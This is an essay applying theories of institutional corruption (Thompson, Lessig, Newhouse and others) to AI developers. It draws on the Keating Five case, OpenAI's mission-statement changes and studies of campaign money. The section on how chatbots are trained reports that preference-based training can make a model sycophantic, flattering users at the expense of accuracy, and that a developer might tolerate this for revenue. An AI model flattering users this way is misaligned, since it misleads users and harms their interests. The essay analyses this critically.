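# Institutional corruption without illegality in AI developers and their training objectives

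## What institutional corruption means

Institutional corruption is a concept from political ethics that covers influences, often lawful, that benefit an institution or its officials while tending to undermine the institution's purpose or legitimate procedures. The political theorist Dennis Thompson developed the idea in the early 1990s to describe damage to the United States Congress that bribery did not explain. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig later made it the basis of a campaign against the way Americans finance elections, and other researchers have applied it to drug companies, hospitals, universities, banks and the press. Companies that build advanced AI also need money, users and suppliers, and those needs may lead them away from the purposes their founders announced. Whether the concept then applies to these companies, or to the objectives on which they train their models, depends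 on its requirements, some of which theorists dispute.

### The Keating Five

Thompson's model case concerns Lincoln Savings & Loan, a California savings bank controlled by the property developer Charles Keating. In March 1986 federal examiners opened an inquiry into the bank's rapid growth and its investments. In April 1987 five senators met regulators about Lincoln: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. All five had taken large contributions from Keating. The government seized Lincoln two years later, which eventually cost taxpayers $2.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Events in the Keating Five Case* (1991).

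Cranston, a California Democrat, went furthest. The Los Angeles Times' *Ethics Panel Says Cranston Broke Rules in Keating Ties* (1991) lists the $994,000 he solicited from Keating: $39,000 for a re-election campaign, $10,000 for old presidential campaign debts, $10,000 for his political action committee, $85,000 for the state party and $850,000 for voter registration groups. Over the same years he contacted federal officials 13 times on Lincoln's behalf, according to the Senate Ethics Committee (Los Angeles Times, *Cranston Harshly Rebuked, Shows Little Remorse*, 1991). In September 1987, after the chairman of the Federal Home Loan Bank Board postponed an inspection of Lincoln, Cranston's fund-raiser sent him a memo that called the delay good news for Keating and advised asking Keating for $250,000. Two months later Keating's lobbyist brought cheques for that sum to the Capitol, and during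 the same visit Cranston agreed to contact the chairman for Keating.

After a two-year inquiry, the committee concluded that what looks like a sale was something else. In its resolution, reproduced in part in the Los Angeles Times' *Excerpts* (1991), it found that Cranston had violated no law or specific Senate rule, had acted without corrupt intent, and had neither received nor sought any personal financial benefit. Senator Warren Rudman, the committee's vice-chairman, added that Keating's lobbyist, who had immunity and therefore good reason to be truthful, denied any bargain. The committee still reprimanded Cranston, in the strongest terms open to it, for a pattern of conduct that "substantially linked" fund-raising and official acts. It had already closed the other four cases with criticism, of DeConcini and Riegle for the appearance of impropriety and of Glenn and McCain for poor judgment.

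These facts do not fit the idea of bribery well. In a bribe, neither the payment nor the favour is part of the official's job, but senators have to raise money and are supposed to help constituents deal with federal agencies. Lincoln employed hundreds of Californians, and thousands more had deposits there or held its bonds. *When 'Service' Looks Like 'Corruption'* (Bethell, 1989) reported that McCain compared the intervention to helping a woman whose Social Security cheque had not arrived. In *Thrift Thuggery*, the legal commentator Taylor thought it unlikely that a good prosecutor would charge any of the five, since most members of Congress routinely did the same kind of thing to raise campaign money. Cranston pressed that point on the Senate floor, asking whether a senator should help only people who had never contributed, or only those who had not contributed lately. Rudman called the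 speech arrogant and insisted that not everybody did it.

The two senators argued over whether the conduct was normal. That question matters much less on Thompson's account, because conduct can corrupt the institution even when it is normal and each half of it is legitimate.

### Thompson's two concepts

In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, Thompson (2013) defines individual corruption as an official receiving a benefit that does not serve the institution and providing a service under conditions that reveal a quid pro quo motive. In institutional corruption, the benefit is directly useful for one of the institution's purposes, and the institution or its officials systematically provide a service to the benefactor under conditions that tend to undermine the procedures on which the institution's main purposes rely. Both definitions therefore include a gain, an advantage for the outsider, and a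 link between them. Thompson (2018) revises some details of these elements in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*.

Institutional gain consists of goods that are useful mainly in an official role and that the official either needs for the role or cannot help acquiring by performing it. Campaign contributions, endorsements and publicity qualify, but a cheap mortgage or a job for one's spouse does not. A politician may seek these gains entirely out of self-interest, but elections work only if politicians want to win. A legislature can ban bribes outright, but it cannot ban campaign money without finding another way to supply what the money pays for, and Thompson doubts that any likely form of public financing would end the need to raise funds. Drug research also needs funding, though not necessarily directly from drug companies. Thompson distinguishes his argument from an older one, that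 bribes can "grease the wheels" of an inefficient state. A badly paid clerk may need bribes to live on, but the bribes serve no other legitimate function.

In his 1995 book on Congress, Thompson called the outsider's advantage a service and located the impropriety in how a legislator provided it. In his 2018 version, propriety depends on how the advantage is connected to the gain, and the advantage is typically access to an official rather than action by the official. Someone who pays a bribe usually wants a particular contract or tax break, whereas a large contributor gets a better chance than most citizens to exert influence, with no promise about the result. Thompson bases the change on studies that have generally found no significant correlation between contributions and recorded votes but have found that big contributors get more access. Some donors also give to both sides of an issue,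 which makes more sense as a way to get a hearing than as a way to buy a vote. Cranston's conduct fits the revised description well. When he telephoned the bank board's chairman in the summer of 1987, he urged a prompt decision on Lincoln, and the chairman testified that Cranston never said what the decision should be.

In individual corruption, a motive links the gain to the advantage. An accuser has to show that the official knew, or should have known, that the gain came in exchange for the advantage, or solicited it on those terms. For institutional corruption, Thompson uses a tendency test, which asks whether the circumstances in which the official took the gain and gave the advantage are of a kind that tends to undermine the institution's legitimate procedures. This test does not require proof of the official's motive. It would have helped the Ethics Committee. Senator Howell Heflin,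 who led most of the inquiry, conceded that linkage was hard to define and said that senators knew it when they saw it, so Cranston could reply that they had seen only two lawful acts close together in time. The tendency test directs attention to how the office worked. Cranston's fund-raiser often sat in on his meetings with potential contributors about legislative or regulatory matters, and when Keating could not reach the senator or the aide who handled banking, he called the fund-raiser. An office that runs this way will tend to sort requests for help by donation, even if the senator never intends it.

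A tendency to exchange help for money is institutional corruption only if it also damages the institution's procedures, so the test needs a standard for undamaged ones. Thompson's early work used three principles of legislative ethics: deciding on the merits, playing by the rules and sustaining public confidence. Critics ask who chose those norms and which kind of democracy they describe. Thompson answers that the approach can work with many theories of democracy, and that people agree on enough of the basics, such as a fair opportunity to hold representatives accountable, for reform to go ahead. That answer is reasonable for Congress, but anyone applying the test to another kind of institution must first identify its legitimate procedures before claiming that something subverts them.

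The word "institutional" can also mislead, because Thompson uses it to describe how the gain relates to the official's role, not how much damage is done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* objects that routine bribery can wreck an institution as thoroughly as campaign money can, and gives the example of police stations in parts of India that are little more than extortion agencies. Under Thompson's scheme this counts as individual corruption, because the gain is purely personal. The elements also come in degrees, and Thompson expects many real cases to mix the two kinds.

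### Lessig's definition

Under Lessig's 2013 definition, an institution is corrupted when "a systemic and strategic influence which is legal, or even currently ethical" makes it less effective, either by turning it from its purpose or by making that purpose harder to achieve. Lessig compares this influence to a magnet brought close to a compass, which pulls the needle away from magnetic north, where it was designed to point.

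"Systemic" here means regular and predictable. "Strategic" means that others use the influence to cause the deviation, which excludes laziness and most ordinary inefficiency. Money is the most common such influence, but Lessig thinks ideology could corrupt a court without any payment. The words about law and ethics distinguish institutional corruption from familiar offences, and "currently" allows that people who come to recognise the corruption may change the rules.

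The rest of the definition is about effects. Whoever applies it has to say what the institution is for, and an institution without a purpose cannot be corrupted in this sense. The alternative about making a purpose harder to achieve covers partial deviation. For example, an ideological judge will decide most cases as any other judge would, because most cases raise no ideological question. Lessig also counts a loss of public trust, or of the qualities that justify it, where the institution's purpose depends on either. A public health agency, for instance, cannot do its work if people doubt its advice.

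This focus on purpose differs from the view of Thompson, who regards procedures as more fundamental. Governments and many other institutions have multiple purposes that are open to dispute, and if the process for settling them is corrupt, there is no legitimate purpose to appeal to. Thompson therefore treats lost effectiveness and lost trust as usual consequences of institutional corruption rather than as conditions for it.

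### Dependence corruption

Lessig's best-known argument uses a narrower idea, dependence corruption, in which an institution comes to depend on someone other than those it is meant to depend on. In *Institutional Corruptions*, Lessig (2013) explains it with an imaginary country called Lesterland. Only people named Lester, about 0.05 per cent of the population, vote in a preliminary election, and a candidate must do extremely well in it to run in the general election. All citizens then vote, so in a sense the people have the last word. But candidates have strong reasons to please the Lesters and not to change the system that gives the Lesters their power.

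Lessig argues that the United States is Lesterland with campaign funders in place of Lesters. In 2010, about 0.05 per cent of Americans gave the maximum amount to any congressional candidate. The *Federalist Papers*, the essays that defended the Constitution before its adoption, describe a branch of Congress as "dependent upon the People alone". The Constitution's design therefore excludes an additional dependence on funders.

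The additional dependence has to conflict with the intended one. If a representative sample of citizens met, deliberated and filtered the candidates, the candidates would depend on that sample, but it would plausibly stand in for the people. Funders do not stand in for the people, because most Americans could never afford to become one. Lessig uses this requirement to distinguish two cases that Thompson's standard of deciding on the merits seems to judge alike. In one, a union turns out its members to vote for politicians who score 90 per cent on its scorecard. In the other, a business association steers campaign money to politicians who score 90 per cent on its own. The union offers votes, which every adult citizen has and which Lessig calls the common currency of citizenship. The association offers money, which helps to create a dependence that competes with dependence on voters. Once such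 a dependence exists, it belongs to the whole system, so even blameless conduct within the system is part of the corruption.

Thompson has resisted the term, arguing that improper dependence is neither sufficient nor necessary for institutional corruption. It is not sufficient because a politician who relies on a private retainer looks like a case of individual corruption. It is not necessary because a lobbyist who travels with a politician gains access even if the politician does not depend on the lobbyist for anything. Lessig accepts both points and presents dependence corruption as an easy case among many hard ones. But he rejects Thompson's further claim that one usually has to study an institution's procedures to tell whether a dependence is improper. Lessig has the stronger argument about Congress, because a founding text specifies whom its members should depend on. Few institutions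 have a text that clear. For the others, someone must first argue for what the intended dependence is, which takes up most of the effort saved by not studying the institution's procedures.

### What the theories share

Thompson finds three features in all the leading theories. The corruption is equivocal, in that it serves the institution while undermining it, and exploits practices that even an uncorrupted institution would need. It is impersonal, in that the people involved act in their official roles, without a bribe-taker's motive, and often believe they are only doing their jobs. It is also generalisable, so the same pattern can appear outside government, for example when an auditing firm depends on fees from a company whose books it checks, or when a newspaper's editors socialise with the public figures its reporters cover.

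The second of these features is the most contested. The political theorist Mark Warren holds that corrupt agents profess a norm of equal inclusion while violating it. Thompson replies that much institutional corruption happens in the open among people who mean well. The philosopher Seumas Miller holds that corruption typically requires an agent who is in some way at fault. The legal scholar M. E. Newhouse bases the concept on the duties of fiduciaries, people who have undertaken to exercise judgment in another's interest.

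People can be responsible for institutional corruption even if they have no corrupt motive. Lessig faults members of Congress for failing to work to change the system, but not for raising campaign money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can have a duty to change a system only if they are aware of it and of their own part in it, and concludes that legislators also share some responsibility for taking part. That seems right, and it is compatible with the tendency test, which establishes whether a practice is corrupt but not how much blame each participant deserves.

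### Legality and condemnation

Thompson argues that conduct does not have to be legal to count as institutional corruption. He takes Lessig's phrase "which is legal" to mean only that institutional corruption need not involve anything illegal. The aftermath of the Keating case supports him. In 1992 the Senate adopted Rule 43. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Constituent Service*, the rule affirms that senators may press agencies on a petitioner's behalf but forbids them to decide whom to help based on contributions. If institutional corruption had to be permitted by the rules, a senator's office that put donors first both before and after Rule 43 would have stopped being institutionally corrupt in 1992 without changing its conduct. Individual corruption is not always illegal, so illegality does not distinguish it from institutional corruption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy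 notes that before 1977 American companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts.

Lessig also says expressly that his definition does not condemn everything it picks out. A corrupting influence may do more good than harm, reform may have more drawbacks than benefits, and some institutions deserve to fail at their purposes. By this definition the *Washington Post* corrupted Richard Nixon's presidency, since its reporting made the administration less effective and less trusted, and few people would wish that the paper had held back. The Mafia could be corrupted in the same neutral sense. Miller's theory rules that out because it limits corruption to institutions with a legitimate purpose, and Thompson holds that any conception of corruption rests on some normative model of an uncorrupted process. In Lessig's sense, "investors have corrupted this company" is a claim about cause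 and purpose, and whether anyone should act on it takes a separate argument about benefits and drawbacks, but most people who hear the sentence will take it as an accusation.

### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The developer, the company that trains and deploys the model, first trains it to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, then trains it further to give good answers. At every stage, the computer adjusts the numbers in small steps to increase or decrease some quantity, called the training objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for the later stage, that quantity is largely a score from a reward model, a separate model that has learned from people's judgments of answers how to score new ones. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees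 with them, so this training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

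## Whether a private company can be corrupted by seeking profit

A developer may tolerate some sycophancy in its chatbot because flattered users come back and pay. Anyone who calls this institutional corruption must answer the objection that a company exists to make money. Campaign money diverts Congress from its purpose when it draws Congress away from the voters it should answer to. By contrast, on this view, a company should answer to its customers and investors, so doing whatever they will pay for cannot corrupt it in Lessig's sense.

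Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, imagines a drug company called Profitable Pills. Its procedures direct research money to whatever will earn most, regardless of medical importance, so it makes only products such as hair-loss remedies and wrinkle reducers. The American Heart Association learns that the vice-president for research has a weakness for attractive young representatives, and sends several to lobby for heart drugs. Perhaps unconsciously, the vice-president encourages staff to apply the company's standards less strictly to proposals for heart drugs, and the company begins to sell them. The charity has corrupted the company if the company's purpose is to make money, but not if its purpose is to develop new drugs or to improve health.

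The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar consequence for markets in general. If markets exist only to serve the self-interest of those who trade in them, as some people hold, then a government that intervenes for the common good might count as corrupting them. Both results follow from the objection's premise that profit is the purpose. That premise may be true of many companies, but it needs a separate defence for each one.

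### Which purpose counts

Lessig's definition does not supply that defence, because it accepts whatever purpose the institution has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets Lessig as allowing a university that depends on the market to put profit ahead of educational standards, just as a shop may put profit ahead of service.

Many businesses have several purposes. In another of Newhouse's examples, Noel sells Christmas trees to earn money to feed her children. A rich customer offers her a lucrative contract to bake so many Christmas cookies that she has little time left for trees. The customer has diverted the business from selling trees but helped it earn money. Purposes can also change. When Goldman Sachs turned from a partnership into a publicly held corporation in 1999, some partners thought the change corrupted the firm, and others thought the firm had adopted a new purpose,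 creating value for shareholders. Choosing between these descriptions requires a rule about whether the company's purpose is determined by its founders, owners, managers, staff, customers or the law.

Thompson emphasizes procedures, but he regards a procedure as legitimate only if it is necessary to protect the institution from interests that would make it less effective at its primary purposes. Newhouse points out that one must therefore still determine what those purposes are. Thompson says that a corporation's purpose refers primarily to the interests of its stakeholders, but he does not explain how one can tell that this is its purpose.

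Newhouse argues that institutional corruption requires an obligatory purpose, meaning one that an institution must pursue to avoid wronging others. Legislators coerce people through laws, so they wrong those people if they use that power for private ends. A bakery called Patti's Piping Pies has no such purpose. It can bake for profit, for charity or for fun, and can switch to cakes or candlesticks, without wronging anyone. If most companies are like Patti's, most cannot be institutionally corrupt.

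### Companies that manage what belongs to others

In Newhouse's theory, a company acquires an obligatory purpose when it becomes a fiduciary. A fiduciary controls something important that belongs to someone else, such as money, property, confidential information or legal rights, and must use its discretion solely for the owner's purposes. One example is a firm that advises a pension fund on its investments. Money managers often pay such firms large fees for the chance to pitch to the firms' clients, which gives the firms a reason to favour managers who pay over managers who perform well. This is the kind of lawful dependence that Thompson and Lessig describe, in a business that openly aims to make a profit.

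Newhouse sorts the institutions that earlier researchers had called corrupt into Fiduciaries, Frauds, Fiends and Fools. Frauds deceive their customers, Fiends endanger the public, and Fools have bad incentives that make them fail at their own aims. Newhouse argues that only Fiduciaries can be institutionally corrupt. Deceit can help a company gain market share, so a Fraud need not be any worse at achieving its own purpose. Calling it corrupt treats the harm to customers as a symptom of business inefficiency, when the harm itself is the problem. Fools are not corrupt either, because they have only made mistakes.

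This is a substantial concession to the objection. A company owes its customers honesty and fair dealing, but ordinarily not loyalty. Newhouse also resists making every company a fiduciary for its customers. Managers already have a duty to act for shareholders, and a second duty to act solely for customers would require them both to maximise profits and to sell at cost. Researchers who think that some businesses, perhaps including chatbot developers, do owe their customers loyalty should argue for that rather than assume it.

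Even so, managers can corrupt a company by seeking profit. Senior managers of a listed company have a fiduciary duty to its shareholders to protect its long-term value. Newhouse takes the example of the 1980s savings and loan industry, which included Keating's Lincoln, from *Short-Termism at Its Worst* by Malcolm Salter of Harvard Business School. Owners and executives squandered their firms' resources on risky, short-term gains, causing losses so much larger than their own gains that some economists called it looting. The firms were supposed to make money, but their managers corrupted them by making it for the wrong people and over too short a period.

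### Gaming the rules and writing them

Salter defines institutional corruption in business more widely than Newhouse does, as behaviour that the institution supports and that, though not necessarily unlawful, erodes public trust and undermines the company's legitimate processes, core values and "capacity to achieve espoused goals". It typically includes tolerating conflicts of interest, persistently violating accepted norms of fairness, and gaming laws and regulations, which is the subject of Salter's earlier paper *Lawful But Corrupt* (2010).

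Salter's main example is Citigroup's mortgage desk, which in 2007 created a very complex fund whose value depended on subprime mortgages. The bank's marketing presented it as a neutral go-between, though it had significantly influenced what went into the fund and had bet against it. Citigroup had warned investors in general terms that it might do so, and its conduct was probably legal. Salter also objects to what he calls the rule-making game, in which companies lobby to weaken the rules that will govern them. Banks did this when they won technical exemptions from the Volcker rule, a 2010 law meant to stop federally insured banks from trading on their own account.

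Newhouse classes the Citigroup case under Frauds and the lobbying under Fiends. He has the stronger argument where a company's only aim is profit. The betrayed investors and the weakened law are real harms, but neither shows that Citigroup became worse at serving its purpose. Salter's definition works better for a company with stated goals beyond profit. For example, a bank that promises neutrality and then earns money by abandoning it has damaged something it claimed to value.

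In *On corrupt institutions*, Mitchell (2024) distinguishes a corrupted institution, which something has degraded, from a corrupt one, which is itself abusive. Systematic cheating may have corrupted the 2012 London Olympics without making the Games corrupt. Mitchell thinks that Thompson and Lessig mostly describe degradation. On Mitchell's account, an institution is corrupt when private gain improperly motivates its rules, as when a parliamentary pay committee has rules that let members ensure themselves exorbitant salaries. A rule with innocent origins can become corrupt later, because its corruption depends on the purpose that keeps it in force. The motive is improper if it makes the rule a poor means to the good that the institution claims to do.

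This approach suits companies because so much of what they do follows from internal rules about bonuses, targets and who may approve a product. Mitchell adds that a rule which enriches only the institution is not corrupt unless individual office-holders also gain improperly. At a company whose employees own shares, a rule that raises the company's value also enriches many of the people who keep it in force, so whether it meets Mitchell's condition depends mostly on whether their gains are improper. A bonus for higher sales serves the ostensible purpose of a company that claims only to earn money for its owners, but a bonus for launching early may not serve that of a company that claims to put safety first.

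### What the people involved must have done

For some theorists, corruption also depends on what people inside the institution knew or could have done. Miller's example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a large court system whose public funding shrinks gradually over decades. It has fewer magistrates, with less training and more cases, and their decisions get worse. If nobody notices, or could notice, or could do anything about it, Miller calls the decline corrosion. If the magistrates learned of it and could have obtained more money but chose to do nothing, it might become corruption. Under Miller's full definition, either someone must have used the opportunities of their role to do damage that they intended, foresaw or should have foreseen, or a person corrupted by the act must have been able to avoid being corrupted.

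Competition is a weaker defence than it sounds, though executives often say they had no choice because a less careful rival would have taken their customers if they had held back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same trap in bidding for government contracts, where officials ignore any firm that does not pay a bribe, so even unwilling firms pay. It treats this as corruption that has become a collective action problem. The firms know what they are doing, and they could press together for a rule that binds them all. Competition makes restraint harder and may reduce the blame that one company deserves, but the result counts as corrosion rather than corruption only if nobody could have foreseen or prevented the damage, alone or with others.

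According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti argue in their 2021 book *Political Corruption* that an official acts corruptly by using the powers of an office for an agenda that does not fit the mandate for which those powers were given. They also hold that an institution consists of its office-holders' interrelated actions, so it can be corrupt only if the conduct of some of its members is corrupt. The wrong is done to colleagues, who are entitled to ask one another to account for how they use their powers. On this theory, a teacher who gives good marks in return for sexual favours acts corruptly because of the injustice to other teachers. The encyclopedia objects that the main corruption is surely in the teacher's relationship with the students.

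Ceva and Ferretti write about public institutions, but a company also gives people powers for particular reasons. An employee who has the power to delay an unsafe product but approves it to meet a growth target would struggle to justify this to colleagues by the terms of the job. Their theory focuses on particular decisions and the reasons for them, which is useful when a company blames "the market". The theory has two weaknesses here. Users and the public hold no office in the company, so it gives little attention to the people most likely to suffer. A sales target can also shift hundreds of small decisions in one direction even if every employee sincerely believes each one fits the mandate. A search for someone with an improper agenda could miss that pattern, which Thompson's tendency test can detect.

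### Relabelled market failures

Néron (2014), in *À quoi sert la conception institutionnelle de la corruption ?*, sympathises with the institutional approach but doubts that it puts adequate limits on what counts as corruption. Some factories lawfully pollute the air, giving customers cheap goods while harming people who live nearby. Some companies obey the law on misleading advertising but still hide information from buyers and dupe them. By the institutional definition, both practices look like clear cases of corruption, because they are regular and predictable and prevent the market from performing its function of allocating resources efficiently.

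Economists call pollution a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the transaction, and say that the advertisers exploit an information asymmetry. Philosophers can add that both practices are unjust. Néron asks what calling them corrupt adds, and points out that governments built much of the twentieth-century welfare state to correct injustices and market failures without needing to call them corrupt. An earlier paper on business ethics, *La moralité implicite du marché* (Néron, 2010), used the concept of market failure to help explain what companies owe to others.

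The warning is sound for the two examples, partly because they move the charge from the company to the market. A polluting manufacturer may be doing exactly what its owners created it to do, in which case the failure lies in the market. But the case is different if the polluter was founded to clean up rivers and began polluting after it came to depend on a chemical firm for its income. The language of externalities describes the damage to the river equally well in both cases, but it leaves out what happened to the second company. The word "corruption" adds information when a company has abandoned a purpose distinct from profit for the sake of income.

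### One decision at three companies

Suppose Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the safety testing of a new model from eight weeks to two, because a rival is about to launch and they would lose customers by waiting. The decision, the motive and the risk to the public are the same in each case.

Meta is an ordinary listed company with a mission statement about connecting people, but its directors answer to shareholders and may put earnings first. If earning money is its purpose, the cut has not diverted it from that purpose. Newhouse could call Meta corrupt only if its managers had sacrificed the shareholders' long-term interests, for instance by risking a disaster that would destroy the company's value to hit a quarterly target. Otherwise the complaint against Meta is that it endangers people, which makes it a Fiend in Newhouse's scheme and a source of externalities in Néron's.

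Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public benefit named in its charter. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. For such a company, the same cut looks like a diversion by Lessig's definition, a failure to pursue espoused goals by Salter's, and, if the company's rules reward it, a sign of a corrupt institution by Mitchell's. Newhouse's theory is harder to satisfy, because a duty to weigh two interests is weaker than a duty to serve one alone, and humanity has not entrusted Anthropic with anything the way a client entrusts money to a trustee.

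OpenAI went further than Anthropic in its 2018 charter by declaring that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The declaration uses Newhouse's term, but it alone does not create the relationship that Newhouse describes, because OpenAI still has no resource belonging to humanity to manage. The better argument concerns the nonprofit at the top of the group, now called the OpenAI Foundation. A charity holds its assets for charitable purposes, so its directors cannot treat them as their own. The foundation's tax filing for 2024, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, describes each of its related organisations as "legally bound to pursue the Organization's mission". If that is right, the mission constrains the business as well as the charity.

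It is reasonable for companies that promised more to face an additional charge, because they benefit from the employees, donors and public trust that their promises attract. But a company that faces this charge has not necessarily behaved worse than one that doesn't. If the shortened tests let through a dangerous model, people harmed by Meta's model would have the same complaint as people harmed by any other company's, and that complaint may be far more serious than corruption.

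### Rewriting the mission

If the verdict depends on a stated purpose, a company might escape it by stating a different one. OpenAI's tax filings give a real case to consider. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reproduces the wording for each year from 2016 to 2024. There are six versions:

| Tax years | Main aim | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Reference to safety |
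|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole | Yes | Help the world build safe AI |
| 2018–2019 | The same, without a promise to share plans openly | Yes | The same |
| 2020 | The same, with small changes of wording | Yes | The same |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that benefits humanity | Yes | Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | The same, plus "safely" |
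| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | No | None |

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the last change, which removed the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, he observes that it coincided with OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business increasingly focused on profits. According to Gioino, Ebrahim thinks that OpenAI is putting profits above the safety of its products, and that without the word "safely" it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI says that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Some evidence supports this, since OpenAI used nearly the same short sentence in its 2018 charter, and the 2024 filing still refers elsewhere to AI that "safely benefits humanity". The word "safely" was also a recent addition to the mission,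 appearing only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although every earlier version mentioned safe AI in some form.

OpenAI also deleted the phrase about financial return, which had been in its mission for eight years, and this deletion matters more for institutional corruption. Like "dependent upon the People alone" in Lessig's argument about Congress, the phrase named a purpose and ruled out a competing dependence. While it was there, a critic could quote OpenAI's own mission to show that a need to satisfy investors was improper. Now the critic has to show that this need makes the technology less beneficial. Gioino reports that in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured. The timing does not prove that investors caused the new wording, but a company under that pressure had a clear reason to drop the phrase.

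The theorists disagree about whether an institution can avoid the charge of corruption by rewriting its mission. Lessig's definition takes the purpose as given, so a new purpose becomes the standard for later conduct. For Newhouse, a fiduciary's purpose changes only if the person it serves changes it or ends the arrangement. A fiduciary that changes its purpose on its own authority commits institutional corruption, whereas Patti, who is not a fiduciary, can switch to candlesticks whenever she likes. Mitchell imagines members of a parliamentary pay committee who evade the procedure for appointing independent colleagues, then amend the rules to permit what they have been doing. They are then no longer breaking the rules, but Mitchell concludes that there is at least as much corruption as before. The example depends on the committee still claiming to set fair pay. If it announced that it existed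 to enrich members of parliament, people would object to it on other grounds.

The most defensible position is to judge the rewriting of a mission by the old purpose and later conduct by the new one. A company may change its mission freely if nobody relied on it, but one that raised donations or recruited staff for a public purpose needs a reason that serves that purpose. "We need the investment" calls for scrutiny, though it could still be a good reason if the company can do nothing useful without the money. OpenAI still claims to act for all of humanity, so a practice that sacrificed people's interests for revenue would conflict with its new mission too.

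### Five questions for later cases

Five questions, drawn from these theories, help to separate institutional corruption from other faults:

1. What is the purpose? The best evidence is a legal duty or charter, followed by public commitments on which people have relied. If the only purpose is profit, the charge usually fails, and fraud, negligence or injustice may describe the fault better.
2. What is the dependence? An accuser should be able to name who supplies the money, users, computing power or staff, and what would happen if they withdrew. Thompson would also accept a looser influence, such as privileged access.
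3. Does it tend to divert the institution? All companies need revenue, so the need alone shows nothing. There has to be a pattern in which the dependence pulls decisions away from the purpose, or weakens the procedures that protect it.
4. Would the fault remain without the dependence? If a developer with secure funding would have made the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be incompetence, dishonesty or the difficulty of the task.
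5. Could those responsible have acted otherwise? This includes what they could have done together with competitors or through the law. If they could neither have foreseen nor prevented the damage, Miller would call it corrosion. Thompson and Lessig could still call it corruption, but there would be little reason to blame anyone for it.

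## How lawful dependence bends judgment in Congress, medicine and finance

A charge of institutional corruption needs evidence that a dependence changes decisions. That evidence is hard to get because the people who give money choose who receives it. Donors give to politicians who already agree with them, drug companies send sales representatives to doctors who already prescribe a lot, and manufacturers fund trials of drugs they expect to work. In each case, payments and favourable decisions would go together even if the payments changed nothing.

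Researchers have three main ways to deal with this. In a randomised experiment, they choose at random which officials learn about the money, so the groups differ only by chance. In a before-and-after study, they follow the same decision-maker through a change in payment, ideally alongside another whose payment stayed the same. In a correlational study, they compare people who received money with people who did not, and adjust for the other differences they can measure. Correlational studies are the most common and the easiest to misread. When researchers have also followed the same people over time, the apparent effect of the money has often shrunk.

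### Votes in Congress

*Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2022) describes an influential survey of 40 papers that compared the contributions legislators receive with how they vote. The survey concluded that there was little evidence of an effect. Such comparisons can overstate the influence of money when donors give to legislators who already agree with them, but they can also understate it. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) explains that donors may give to wavering legislators and not to safe supporters. The recipients might then support the donors no more often than other legislators do, even though the money influenced them.

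Grier and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying two very similar votes. In 2013 an amendment to cut federal support for sugar producers failed narrowly in the House, 206 to 221. The sugar industry then raised its contributions to sitting members by more than half, after adjusting for inflation, and in 2018 a similar amendment failed 137 to 278. The analysis uses only the 93 districts whose representative voted differently the second time, so anything constant about a district, such as the number of sugar farms, cannot explain the result. In the statistical model, a representative with no sugar money had about a 75 per cent chance of voting for reform, and one with $15,500 had about a 20 per cent chance.

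This is good before-and-after evidence, but it does not completely rule out that the money followed the votes. The industry concentrated its extra giving on districts where a new member had replaced a supporter of reform, and some of those new members may have received money because they already favoured the subsidy. But the result also holds for the 53 members who changed their own votes, which makes that explanation less likely.

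Sugar is also an unusually favourable case for donors. The programme costs each American roughly $10 a year, too little for most people to organise against. The sugar industry gave House members $5.2 million in 2018, compared with $152,900 from the three largest candy companies. Grier and colleagues think this helps to explain why studies of a single issue with an obvious beneficiary tend to find an effect, while studies of broad measures, such as all business contributions, tend to find little.

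If politicians routinely repaid corporate donors, a donor's shares should rise when its candidate wins. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch use data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms to compare firms whose candidate barely won with firms whose candidate barely lost. They found essentially no difference in share prices, and could rule out an average gain above 0.3 per cent of a firm's value. An earlier paper, Akey's *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (2013), made the same comparison after close special elections and found a difference of between 1.7 and 6.8 per cent. The later study deserves more weight as an estimate of the average effect because its sample is much larger, although even 0.3 per cent of a large company would be worth far more than most contributions.

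### A randomised test of access

The evidence on access is stronger, because Kalla and Broockman ran an experiment. CREDO Action, a liberal political organisation, wanted members of Congress to cosponsor a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each to meet about a dozen local CREDO members, who had all donated to political campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups of three with similar voting records and districts, then randomly chose one office in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as political donors. The other two offices received the same email, except that it called the visitors constituents.

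| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Member or any senior staffer | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether a group got a meeting, but groups described that way were offered meetings with more senior people. The percentages rest on small numbers. About eight of 64 offices offered donors a meeting with the member or chief of staff, and three of 127 offered one to constituents. A gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, but the true effect could be much larger or smaller than the estimate.

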